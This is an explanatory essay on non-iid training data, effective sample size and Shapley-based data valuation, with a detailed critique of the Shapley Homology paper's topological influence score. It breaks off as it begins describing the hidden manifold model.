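# Non-iid training data and the manifold structure of samples

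## What the independence assumption says and what it leaves open

Machine learning models learn from examples, such as labelled photographs, patient records or pages of text. Each example is a sample (a row of the data), and each quantity recorded within it is a feature (a column). To predict how a model will do on examples outside its training data, researchers usually assume that the samples are independent and identically distributed, or iid. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives the working definition: all training and test examples come from one data-generating distribution, and no example affects the generation of another. In symbols, for samples $z_1,\dots,z_n$,

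$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_1)\,p(z_2)\cdots p(z_n).$$

Independence permits the product, and identical distribution permits the same $p$ in every factor. Tosses of one coin satisfy both conditions, but real datasets seldom do so exactly. Researchers have criticized the assumption in many ways. *Shapley Homology* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), for example, argues that it simplifies the manifold (roughly, the underlying shape) of structured data. Such criticisms tend to combine several claims about data, which have to be separated before anyone can test them.

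### What the assumption is for

Suppose a spam filter will misfile 8% of future mail, and we estimate that rate by counting its mistakes on 1,000 messages. If the messages come from the same distribution as future mail, the expected error rate on them is also 8%. If they are also independent, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is $\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92/1000}$, or about 0.9 percentage points, and quadrupling the number of messages halves it.

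That reasoning holds for a filter fixed before the count. Training breaks this condition because it picks whichever filter does best on those same messages. A flexible enough model can memorise all 1,000 labels and make no training errors while learning nothing about spam. Under iid sampling, the gap between training error and future error can still be bounded if training chooses from a limited set of filters. With 1,000 candidate filters and 10,000 iid messages, Hoeffding's inequality puts every candidate's training error within 2.3 percentage points of its future error, with probability at least 95%. A modern neural network has far too many candidates for such a simple bound to be useful, which is one reason practitioners set some data aside.

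*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the division of data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Cross-validation repeats the division so that each part of the data serves once as the test set. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (2019), a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes cross-validation as the de facto standard for checking models and urges users to identify its implicit assumptions. For iid samples, a random split needs no further justification, because every sample could equally well have landed in either set.

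A random split requires only that samples be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than iid. Samples are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out that exchangeable samples are identically distributed but not necessarily independent, and they give drawing without replacement as an example. The second card from a shuffled deck has the same probability of being an ace as the first, 4/52, but if the first card is an ace, the probability for the second falls to 3/51.

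Exchangeability is enough to bound a model's error on a new sample with known probability, even if the samples are not independent and the model is poor. Suppose a model has made predictions for 99 held-out samples, and a new sample is exchangeable with them. If there are no ties, the new sample's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error.

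Shuffling any finite pool of data makes the shuffled sequence exchangeable, whatever the pool contains. A random test set is therefore always a fair sample of the pool, but shuffling does not affect whether the pool resembles the cases the model will later be used on. If the pool holds ten photographs from each of 100 phones, a random split puts photographs from most phones in both the training and test sets. The test error then estimates the model's error on other photographs from those 100 phones, which may be lower than its error on photographs from a new phone.

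### Four claims under one label

Writers use "non-iid" for at least four things. One is that samples depend on each other. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of consecutive video frames, which are nearly the same picture. Patients of one medical practice also tend to resemble each other in income, age and treatment, according to *Clustered data*, a public health teaching page from HealthKnowledge. Goodfellow describes how an attacker can create dependence by finding one input that a model gets wrong and sending it repeatedly, so that a model with a 1% error rate on independent inputs is wrong every time.

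Samples can also come from different distributions. For example, a model trained on one hospital's records may be used to make predictions for another hospital with a different patient population. *Machine Learning with Interdependent and Non-identically Distributed Data* (Darrell, Kloft and colleagues, 2015) gives this example and lists it separately from data points that are correlated in time or space. The distinction is useful because the two problems cause different errors. Dependence leaves an average centred on the right value but makes it less certain than it looks. A change of distribution moves the centre, and adding more samples from the wrong hospital makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

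People also say "non-iid" when the features inside a sample depend on each other. For example, tall people tend to weigh more, and neighbouring pixels tend to share a colour. In the conference tutorial *Deep Non-IID Learning*, Zhao and Cao (2023) use the term for dependent features as well as for dependent samples and differing distributions, and they say that this goes beyond its statistical meaning. Statistically, iid constrains how rows relate to each other, but the columns within a row may depend on each other in any way. The label is also a column, so a model can predict it from the other columns only if it depends on them.

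The remaining claim is that samples differ in influence. A sample's influence is how much a trained model, or one of its predictions, changes when the model is retrained without that sample. In a survey of 1,000 incomes, a single very rich respondent can double the average, even if the interviewers picked all 1,000 people independently from one population.

"Non-iid" has a narrower use in federated learning, which trains one shared model across many phones or institutions (the clients) while each keeps its own data. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the term there typically means that clients hold different distributions. For example, photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia and zoos, people slant their letters differently when writing the same words, and readers in different regions attach different sentiments to the same sentence. *Modular Federated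 Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025) lists four core types of non-iid data, all of them differences in distribution between clients. The first paper, a 2019 survey, also covers dependence over time. Phones mostly join training at night, when they are idle and charging, so the location of the available data shifts with the time zones. But typical federated learning results address a different problem from the dependence among video frames or duplicated documents.

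Whether samples count as dependent or as differently distributed can depend on what the observer knows. Suppose 90% of the photographs on one phone show cats, and 10% of those on another do. For someone who knows which phone each photograph came from, the photographs are independent draws from two different distributions. Now suppose a fair coin picks the phone, and two photographs are drawn from it. For someone who doesn't know which phone was picked, each photograph shows a cat with probability 1/2, so the two are identically distributed. But they are dependent, because both show cats with probability $(0.9^2+0.1^2)/2 = 0.41$, whereas independence would give 0.25.

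*Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) uses the same kind of example, with urns instead of phones, to illustrate a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. *Do Finetti* (2024) describes exchangeable data as a mixture of conditionally iid data. This means that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a distribution were first picked at random and iid samples were then drawn from it. The sequence has to be infinite, so the result doesn't cover cards dealt from a deck, which runs out. Which description is useful depends on the purpose. Someone building a model for one particular phone has to deal with differing distributions, while a company that wants to know its average accuracy over all phones has to deal with dependent samples.

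### Independent draws from a curved surface

A greyscale photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static, and real photographs occupy a thin part of it. The data manifold is the lower-dimensional surface, within the space of all possible inputs, on or near which real inputs are supposed to lie. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable under a fixed lamp each have a million pixel values, but the turntable's angle alone determines them all. The pictures form a closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of one. If the lamp's brightness also varied, the intrinsic dimension would be two.

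Samples can be iid and still lie on such a surface. If we spin the turntable to a random angle before each picture, the pictures are iid even though they all lie on the curve. For a simpler example, suppose we repeatedly draw an angle $\theta$ independently and uniformly from the full circle and record two features, $x=\cos\theta$ and $y=\sin\theta$. The points are iid because the angles are. They lie on a one-dimensional curve in the plane, and their features are strongly dependent, since $x^2+y^2=1$ leaves at most two possible values of $y$ for any $x$. But the correlation between $x$ and $y$ is zero, so a check for linear correlation would miss this dependence.

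The definition of iid puts no restriction on $p$, which may concentrate all its probability on a curve, a sphere or a much more complicated shape. Evidence that data lie on a manifold is therefore not evidence against iid. Dependence between samples does affect how much of the manifold they reveal. A hundred pictures of a cup taken at independent angles will cover most of the circle of possible views, while a hundred consecutive frames from a slow turn will cover only a short arc of the same circle.

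### Independent draws with unequal influence

Unequal influence is just as compatible with iid, and a straight line through five points is enough to show it. Let the points have $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ and $10$, and fit the line by least squares. The leverage of a point is the weight of its label in its own fitted value: with a leverage of 0.92, raising the label by 1 raises the line at that point by 0.92. For a line through $n$ points the leverage is

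$$h_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean, here 4. The squared distances from the mean add up to 50.

| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the mean | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 |
| Leverage | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

Leverage depends only on the positions of the points, while influence also depends on their labels. Suppose the first four labels equal $x$, so the line through those points predicts 10 at $x=10$. If the fifth label is 5, the line fitted to all five points predicts 5.4 there. Including the fifth point moves the prediction by 4.6, which is 0.92 times the difference of 5 between its label and the original prediction. If the fifth label is 10 instead, an error of 5 in the label at $x=4$ moves the line at that point by only 1. When all five labels equal $x$, removing the far point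 does not change the line, regardless of that point's leverage.

None of this involves dependence between samples. The five positions could be iid draws from a long-tailed distribution, in which an occasional distant value is normal. Under the iid assumption, each place in the dataset is equally likely, before the draw, to hold an influential sample, provided that training ignores the order of the data. After the draw, the samples differ in influence, often by a lot. So the assumption does not justify the step from "iid" to "equally influential", which Zhang and colleagues treat as implicit in common practice.

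Removing one sample at a time is a natural way to measure influence, but it has a blind spot. If two samples are copies, removing either may change very little, because the other is still there, and both look worthless. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, handles copies better. Imagine players joining a coalition one by one. A player's marginal contribution is the change in the coalition's worth at the moment of joining, and the Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all orders in which the players could join. For $n$ players in a set $N$, with $v(S)$ the worth of a coalition $S$,

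$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before player $i$. The players can be samples, where $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on $S$, or features, where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known.

Suppose the worth of a collection is the number of distinct documents in it, and a collection has three documents, two of them identical. The unique document always adds 1, so its Shapley value is 1. Each copy adds 1 only if it is added before the other copy, which happens in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. The values sum to 2, the worth of the full collection. One-at-a-time removal would give each copy a value of zero. However, the Shapley value requires a lot of computation. With $n$ documents, the sum for each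 one runs over $2^{n-1}$ coalitions, which is more than half a million for 20 documents, and datasets are much larger than that.

### How many independent samples the data are worth

Statisticians can often quantify the precision lost when samples depend on each other. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter by Kalton, Brick and Lê in a United Nations volume on household surveys, defines the effective sample size as the size of an independent sample that would give the same precision. Survey researchers need this measure because they interview many households in each of a few districts, and neighbours resemble each other.

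The simplest case has $n$ samples in clusters of equal size $m$, with a correlation $r$ between any two members of a cluster and none between clusters. Let each sample have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their sum is then $n\sigma^2$ from the samples taken singly, plus $n(m-1)r\sigma^2$ from the pairs, because each sample has $m-1$ companions in its cluster. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average, $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)r]$. An independent sample has the same variance if its size is

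$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

A thousand samples in clusters of 10 with $r=0.5$ thus have an effective sample size of about 182. With $r=0$ it is the full 1,000, and with $r=1$ it is 100, one per cluster. Enlarging the clusters barely helps. With 100 clusters and $r=0.5$, the effective sample size stays below 200 however many samples each cluster contributes, and only new clusters can raise it further. For the two phones with their different shares of cats, $r$ is 0.64, so ten photographs from one phone have an effective sample size of about 1.5.

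Correlations in the field are often much lower than that. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, computed $r$ for 112 variables among patients of 73 practices in and around Vermont and found a median of 0.0185. Even correlations this small noticeably reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. In HealthKnowledge's example of a trial with 25 patients at each of four practices and $r=0.017$, the 100 patients are equivalent to 71 independent ones.

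The highest correlation in the Vermont data, 0.288, was for whether a patient's creatinine test (a check on the kidneys) was up to date, which depends partly on the habits of the practice. With about 120 patients per practice, the formula gives an effective sample size of roughly 250 for the 8,808 patients. The true figure is lower because the practices vary in size and, as Kalton and colleagues show, unequal clusters reduce the effective sample size more. For the patients' age, with $r=0.077$, the same formula gives over 800. The effective sample size therefore depends on the question as well as the dataset.

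Tests of language models have the same structure, since a reading test usually asks several questions about each passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors that ignore this grouping with standard errors that allow for it, using scores of models made by the AI company Anthropic. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Variance is proportional to the square of the standard error, so about nine questions carried as much information as one independent question. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so the effect of clustering can differ greatly between tests. When no formula fits, an analyst can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole clusters instead of single items, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

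These figures all describe the precision of an average. It is harder to say how much a model learns from dependent samples, because $r$ differs between variables and a neural network learns many regularities at once. A model may learn little more about cat breeds from ten photographs of one cat in ten different rooms than from a single photograph, but nearly as much about furniture as from ten independent samples.

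## A topological measure of each sample's influence

Ten near-identical photographs contain less than ten times as much information as one, so it would be useful to score each sample by what it adds to the others. In *Shapley Homology*, Zhang and colleagues compute such a score from the distances between samples, without training a model. They divide a topological property of the whole dataset, such as its number of separate clusters, among the samples and call each sample's share its influence. Influence in the usual sense depends on a trained model, and only experiments can show whether the two quantities agree.

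### Why leave the model out

Researchers commonly assume that training samples are iid. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers who do so implicitly treat all samples as equally influential. In practice, some samples have much more influence than others. For example, Koh and Liang found in 2017 that certain training samples strongly affect a model's decisions on certain test samples.

According to Zhang and colleagues, this unequal influence motivated three areas of research. In data poisoning, an attacker adds a few corrupted samples to damage a model. Model improvement methods give influential samples more weight when data are imbalanced or partly corrupted, or condense a large dataset into a few synthetic samples to speed up training. Explanation methods trace a model's decisions to representative training samples.

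Many of these methods use a neural network to find the influential samples. But a few poisoned samples can plant a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger) even when the attacker doesn't know which model the victim will train, so Zhang and colleagues looked for properties of the data that hold for any model.

### From distances to scores

The calculation starts with a distance between samples and a radius $r$. For strings, Zhang and colleagues use the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. They link any two samples that are at most $r$ apart. The links divide the dataset into connected components, which are groups of samples joined by chains of links. The Betti number of order 0, written $\beta_0$, is the number of components. The Betti number of order 1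 counts holes or tunnels, as *Topological Data Analysis for Object Data* (2018) explains. Pictures of a cup taken as it turns through a full circle, with links between neighbouring views, form one component with one hole.

Zhang and colleagues define the links through a Čech complex, which puts a ball of radius $r$ around every sample and connects samples whose balls overlap. Their worked examples follow a slightly different rule. With radius 1, the Čech rule would connect the strings 00 and 11, because the balls around them both contain 01, but the examples treat these strings as separate because they are two edits apart. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) calls a complex that links samples by their pairwise distance a Vietoris–Rips complex. In Euclidean space, the choice between the two complexes hardly matters for counting components, because two balls of radius $r$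 overlap exactly when their centres are at most $2r$ apart.

Each sample's raw score is its average effect on the number of components:

$$s(x_i)=\sum_{C}p_C\,\bigl|\beta_0(C\cup\{x_i\})-\beta_0(C)\bigr|.$$

Here $C$ runs over all subsets of the other samples, including the empty one, and $p_C$ is the weight of $C$ in the Shapley value.

Dividing each raw score by the sum of all the scores gives influences $\mu(x_i)$ that add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues treat these as probabilities and use their entropy, $H=-\sum_i\mu(x_i)\log\mu(x_i)$, to measure the dataset's complexity.

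Their smallest worked example has three strings. At length 4 these are 1111, 0000 and 0001. With $r=1$, only 0000 and 0001 share a link, since 1111 is at least three edits from both. Adding 1111 to any subset of the others creates a new component, so its raw score is 1. The score of 0000 depends on whether 0001 is already there:

| Strings already present | Components before | Components after | Change | Weight |
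|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1111 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 0001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 1111 and 0001 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to 1/2, and 0001 gets the same score by symmetry. The raw scores sum to 2, so the influences are 0.5 for 1111 and 0.25 for each of the other two. The entropy is $0.5\log 2+2\times 0.25\log 4=1.5\log 2$, or about 1.04 with natural logarithms. Three equally influential strings would have an entropy of $\log 3$, about 1.10.

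These raw scores equal the Shapley values of one unique document and two identical ones. When every cluster is tight enough that all its members are linked to one another, the method divides one unit of credit equally within each cluster. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance*, derive the same rule for a model that needs one sample from each group of interchangeable samples. Each member of a group of $m$ gets $1/m$ of the group's value.

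### Samples that connect clusters

The absolute value in the formula matters when a sample connects others. Suppose three samples lie in a row, with links only between neighbours. If the two ends are already present, adding the middle sample reduces the number of components from 2 to 1. In the ordinary Shapley value, this change of $-1$ cancels the $+1$ that the middle sample contributes when it comes first, so its value is zero. Zhang and colleagues count both changes as positive because they want to measure any effect on the topology. The middle sample then scores 2/3 and each end 1/2. The absolute value also lets the scores be interpreted as probabilities, which can't be negative.

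The method, however, loses much of what justifies the Shapley value. *LandscapeSHAP* (Milićević, 2026) lists the four axioms that uniquely determine that value. Players' values add up to the worth of the full coalition (efficiency), interchangeable players get equal values (symmetry), the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game (linearity), and a player who never changes a coalition's worth gets zero. The three samples in a row form one component, but their raw scores add up to 5/3, so efficiency fails. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score keeps symmetry but loses linearity and the carrier axiom, which includes efficiency. A sample with no effect on any subset still scores zero.

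The entropy is harder to justify as a measure of complexity. Among $n$ samples it is largest, at $\log n$, when all have equal influence. That happens when no samples are linked, when every pair is linked, and when the links form a single closed ring. So $n$ photographs taken all the way around an object on a turntable would have the same entropy as a tight clump of $n$ near-copies, although only the ring has a hole. The entropy is lower for a star, where the only links join one central sample to each of the others. With five samples, the centre of the star has an influence of 0.41 and the entropy is 1.49, compared with $\log 5\approx 1.61$.

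Counting holes instead of components would distinguish the ring from the clump, but Zhang and colleagues point out that there are often no holes to count. No subset of the three strings contains one, so all the raw scores would be zero. They also consider higher-order Betti numbers hard to interpret, though these can be informative for some data. Ramos (2024) removed genes from networks of cancer-related genes and measured the effect on the Betti number of order 2, which counts enclosed voids. Only known driver genes and other cancer-associated genes affected the voids, while passenger genes (those whose mutations don't drive the cancer) did not.

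### Does iid imply equal influence?

Independently drawn points can have unequal leverage, which already shows that the opening inference fails. A more direct test is to average a sample's influence over many iid datasets, so that differences between samples can't be due to one particular draw. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) define a sample's value this way in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*. They fix the sample, repeatedly draw the rest of the dataset from the underlying distribution, and average the sample's Shapley value over the draws. If iid sampling made samples equally influential, these averages should all be the same.

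Kwon, Rivas and Zou (2020), in *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values*, worked out the averages for linear regression. Suppose the true relation is linear with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the sample in question has inputs $x$ and lies a vertical distance $e$ from the true line. For least squares, the expected reduction in squared prediction error from adding it to the other samples has the form

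$$w\,\bigl[(2+h)\,\sigma^2-e^2\bigr],\qquad h=x^{\top}A^{-1}x,\qquad w=\frac{x^{\top}A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-1}x}{(1+h)^2}.$$

Here $A$ is the sum of $x_jx_j^{\top}$ over the other samples, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the whole population. Kwon and colleagues average this expression over datasets and sizes. The bracket determines whether the sample helps or harms, and $w$ determines by how much. A sample usually helps if its squared error is less than about twice the noise variance.

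With a single input, $\Sigma=1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $A=100$ (a typical value for 100 other samples), a sample exactly on the true line at $x=3$ is about eight times as valuable as one on the line at $x=1$. If the sample at $x=3$ instead has an error of 2, adding it makes the model worse on average. All three samples could come from the same distribution, so samples can differ in value even when the data are iid.

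Zhang and colleagues offer a second link between iid data and equal influence, based on the radius $r$. When $r$ is very small, every sample is isolated, and when it is very large, every sample is linked to every other. All influences are equal in both cases, and they say that both correspond to the iid assumption. But the analyst chooses $r$ after collecting the data, so this choice cannot change how the samples were drawn. A thousand pictures taken at independent random angles are iid for any $r$. Ten consecutive video frames can all lie within $r$ of each other and have equal scores, even though they are strongly dependent.

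The broader claim that the iid assumption simplifies the manifold has a similar problem, because random draws can reveal a manifold's topology. *The Topology of Probability Distributions on Manifolds* (2013) studies balls of radius $r$ around $n$ random points on an $m$-dimensional manifold. If $r$ shrinks as $n$ grows, but slowly enough to keep $nr^m$ above a certain multiple of $\log n$, the Betti numbers of the union of the balls eventually equal those of the manifold. *On topology estimation of submanifolds in Riemannian manifolds by random points* (Mirzaie, 2025) extends results of this kind to surfaces inside curved spaces, with conditions on the curvature. The criticism is more plausible as a criticism of methods that weight every sample equally without using its neighbours, but researchers can change those methods while keeping the iid assumption.

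### Deleting nodes from graphs

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks to tell whether a graph has one, two or three connected components. They ran 20 trials, each with 6,000 random graphs of 8 to 14 nodes, divided equally among the three classes. Every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked, and this chance varied between trials from 0.02 to 0.21. They trained each network on 5,400 graphs and kept the other 600 for testing. They then scored the nodes of each test graph and masked the highest-scoring nodes, the lowest-scoring nodes, or a random selection.

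Masking the highest-scoring nodes reduced accuracy the most, to between 40% and 50%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Masking the lowest-scoring nodes reduced it the least. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their score identifies the nodes that most affect a network's accuracy, and they describe the size of the drop as surprising.

However, each sample in this experiment is a whole graph, and the researchers removed nodes from test graphs without changing the training set. The experiment therefore does not measure the influence of training samples. To test influence in the usual sense, they would have needed to remove high-scoring training samples, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after removing random ones.

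The drop in accuracy may also follow from the definition of the score, which is a node's average effect on the number of components. The network's task is to count those same components. In simple cases, deleting a high-scoring node changes the correct count:

| Node | Raw score | Change in the number of components if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star with four leaves | 1.40 | +3 |
| Isolated node | 1.00 | −1 |
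| Inner node of a path | 0.67 | +1 |
| End of a path | 0.50 | 0 |
| Corner of a triangle | 0.33 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues do not mention relabelling the masked graphs. If they kept the original labels, even a network that counted components perfectly would lose the most accuracy when they masked the highest-scoring nodes. In their illustration, the network counts one component in the original graph, two after they mask the top node and one after they mask the bottom node, which may be the correct counts. If they did relabel the graphs, some may have had four or more components, for which the network had no class. Either way, the fall in accuracy to 40–50% is weak evidence that the networks were fragile.

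### Learning three grammars

The second experiment concerned the entropy of whole datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a string one character at a time, to recognise three regular grammars. A regular grammar is a rule that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can use to accept or reject strings. The simplest accepts only strings of 1s. Another rejects only strings in which an odd-length run of 1s is directly followed by an odd-length run of 0s, so it accepts 1001 and rejects 1011. The third, the parity grammar, accepts only strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s.

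The researchers tested three types of network: simple recurrent networks, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). They ran 20 trials of each type on each grammar, with a new random split of 70% training and 30% test strings for each trial. All three types converged within ten passes through the training data on the first two grammars, although the grammar about runs took a little longer. Training on parity took much longer.

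Zhang and colleagues report entropies of 0 for the grammar of 1s, about 2.30 for the run grammar and $\log M$ for parity, where $M$ is the number of accepted strings. They say that parity has the highest entropy, in agreement with the training results. But they computed the run grammar's figure at length 4, where parity accepts only 8 strings. Parity's entropy at that length is $\log 8\approx 2.08$, below the run grammar's 2.29 at $r=1$, which reverses the ranking they report.

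The ranking changes with length because the entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of accepted strings. Formulas in a follow-up paper, *An Entropy Metric for Regular Grammar Classification and Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Giles, 2021), give the counts for the first two rows below.

| Accepted strings of length | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run grammar | 10 | 18 | 32 | 100 |
| Parity grammar | 8 | 0 | 32 | 128 |
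| Strings beginning with 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |

At length 8, parity has the higher entropy, since $\log 128\approx 4.85$ and the run grammar's cannot exceed $\log 100\approx 4.61$. At odd lengths, parity accepts nothing and has no entropy. Pooling the lengths doesn't settle which is higher. From length 2 to 12, parity accepts 2,730 strings and the run grammar 2,241, but including length 13 raises the run grammar's total to 3,969 and adds nothing to parity's. Zhang and colleagues give the range as 2 to 13, but the size of their datasets for these two grammars, 8,188 strings, is exactly the number of binary strings of lengths 2 to 12.

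The bottom row of the table shows a more basic difficulty, which is that the measure can't distinguish an easy grammar from a hard one. To recognise strings beginning with 1, a network only has to remember the first character. There are $2^{N-1}$ such strings of length $N$, and with $r=1$ each has $N-1$ neighbours, one for each character after the first. Every string has the same pattern of links around it, so all have equal influence and the entropy is $(N-1)\log 2$. Parity has the same entropy at every even length, because it accepts the same number of strings and all of them are isolated.

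Zhang and colleagues give a convincing reason why parity is hard. Changing any one character of an even-length string reverses its label, so a network has to keep track of every character. This explanation concerns the boundary between accepted and rejected strings, but their entropy measure uses only the accepted strings.

Class balance may also explain the training results. If each dataset contained every string of lengths 2 to 12, a network that rejected everything would be right on 67% of the parity strings, 73% of the run-grammar strings and nearly 100% of the strings for the grammar of 1s. The dataset for the grammar of 1s probably was not built that way, since it contains 8,677 strings and only 8,188 exist in that range. The grammar rejects 8,177 of these and accepts 11, so the researchers may have repeated the 11 accepted strings until they had 500. If they did, rejecting everything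 would be right 94% of the time, still the highest of the three, and a random split would have placed copies of the same string in both the training and test sets.

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues replaced the entropy with one that depends only on class balance. They imagine shuffling all $2^N$ strings of length $N$ and counting how often two consecutive strings have different labels. The new entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the expected count, divided by $N$, in the limit of large $N$, which removes the dependence on length. It is 0 for the grammar of 1s, about 0.82 for the run grammar and 1 for parity. In ten trials with each of four types of recurrent network, parity was again the slowest to learn.

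The new measure uses no distances or topology. It gives the same value to a grammar and its complement, which accepts exactly the strings the grammar rejects. The 2019 paper criticised an earlier entropy for this property, but the 2021 paper presents it as matching intuition. The grammar that accepts strings beginning with 1 still gets the highest possible value, because any grammar that accepts a fixed fraction of all strings does.

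### Cost and later work

Computing the scores exactly takes time proportional to $n^3 2^n$. For each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ samples, the algorithm builds a matrix of the links (the graph Laplacian) and counts its zero eigenvalues, which equals the number of components. This is manageable for graphs of 14 nodes, which have 16,384 subsets, but 50 samples have about $10^{15}$ subsets. Zhang and colleagues left faster approximations to future work and suggested using the local structure of the data.

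A sample's effect on the number of components can be calculated exactly within its own component of the full dataset, because it depends only on the samples there. For a thousand samples in 100 separate clusters of 10, this would require about 100,000 subsets instead of $2^{1000}$.

When the components are large, one can estimate the scores by adding the samples in a random order, recording how each changes the number of components, and averaging over many orders. For a related problem, Milićević proves that the number of orders needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of players when estimating one player's value, and grows only logarithmically with it when estimating all of them. The same reasoning applies here. For points in a plane, a new point can connect at most five components, so the change is never more than 4. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 random orders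 are then enough to estimate a sample's score to within 0.05 with 95% probability.

Fast exact methods also exist for similar scores on special graphs. Skibski's *attachment centrality measure for connectivity in networks* rates a node by its role in holding a network together. Computing this rating is #P-complete in general, so a fast exact algorithm is very unlikely. But the computation takes polynomial time on chordal graphs, where every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge joining two nodes that aren't neighbors on the cycle. Abraham, Kötter and colleagues (2006) compute all their vertex ratings in linear time on chordal graphs and some others. Either method would need adapting to handle the absolute value in Zhang and colleagues' score.

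The fixed radius is a separate limitation. Persistent homology, the standard tool of topological data analysis, varies the radius and records the radii at which each component or hole appears and disappears. Components and holes that last over a wide range of radii are more likely to be real than those that vanish quickly. Milićević combines persistent homology with Shapley values to divide credit for a trained model's prediction among the components and holes, but does not score samples.

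Researchers who do score samples have mostly accounted for geometry in other ways. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) treats neighbourhoods as the players and divides credit first among large groups, then within them. Mendoza-Smith (2025), in *Geometric Data Valuation via Leverage Scores*, uses leverage as a substitute for Shapley values. Like topological influence, leverage can be computed without a trained model, but Mendoza-Smith proves that sampling the training data by leverage yields a model close to the one trained on all the data. *Local Shapley* (2026) limits the calculation to the training samples that can affect a given prediction, such as the nearest neighbours in a nearest-neighbour model. It also tests its scores by adding training samples in score order and retraining at each step, a kind of test missing from *Shapley Homology*. In all four settings, accuracy matched or exceeded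 that of methods that consider the whole dataset.

Even a score that is accurate and quick to compute can be a poor guide to which samples to keep. Suppose a dataset has two clusters of 2 samples and one of 10, with every pair of samples in a cluster linked. The topological scores are 1/2 in the small clusters and 1/10 in the large one. Keeping the four highest-scoring samples would take both samples from each small cluster and none from the large one, although one sample from each cluster would cover all three. Bai and Zhi found a similar problem with other fixed scores. When they selected 10 samples from data with 10 groups, ranking by Shapley value covered 6.0 groups on average and ranking by leverage covered 6.7. Choosing each sample based on those already selected covered 9.7.

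## What a network learns when inputs lie on a hidden surface

Distances between samples can show the shape of a dataset, but not how that shape affects what a network learns. This is hard to study with real data, because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from. Physicists who study learning therefore make artificial datasets whose distribution they know exactly. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2019) introduced the hidden manifold model, which generates inputs that all lie on a surface of chosen dimension. The samples are iid, so any effect of the surface has to come from dependence between the features within each sample.

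### Inputs that look like static

Much of the earlier theory used the teacher-student setup. A network with fixed random weights (the teacher) labels the inputs, and another network (the student) learns from the labelled examples. Every component of every input is drawn separately from a standard normal distribution, so both the features and the samples are independent. Displayed as an image, such an input would look like static. The setup is convenient because researchers know the teacher's weights and can calculate how the student's error changes during training.

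Goldt and colleagues tested whether networks trained this way behave like networks trained on real images. They trained small networks with one layer of hidden units to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. They trained the networks in pairs that differed only in their random starting weights and counted how often the two disagreed. On MNIST test images, networks with at least three hidden units disagreed about as often as they made mistakes. On static, larger networks disagreed more often. The networks in each pair had learned similar functions on the region where digits lie, but their functions differed elsewhere.

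In the teacher-student setup, by contrast, when the teacher had four hidden units, students with four or more recovered its function almost exactly, so any two of them agreed on all inputs.

The test error also followed a different course during training. In the teacher-student setup, it stayed constant for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but Goldt and colleagues saw no such plateau on MNIST. During a plateau, all the student's hidden units do roughly the same job, and the error falls again only when each starts to match a particular hidden unit of the teacher.

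### Building the surface

The recipe begins with $D$ hidden coordinates $c$, which are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A fixed matrix $F$ with $D$ rows and $N$ columns mixes them into $N$ values, and a nonlinear function $f$ bends each value separately:

$$x=f\!\left(\frac{cF}{\sqrt{D}}\right).$$

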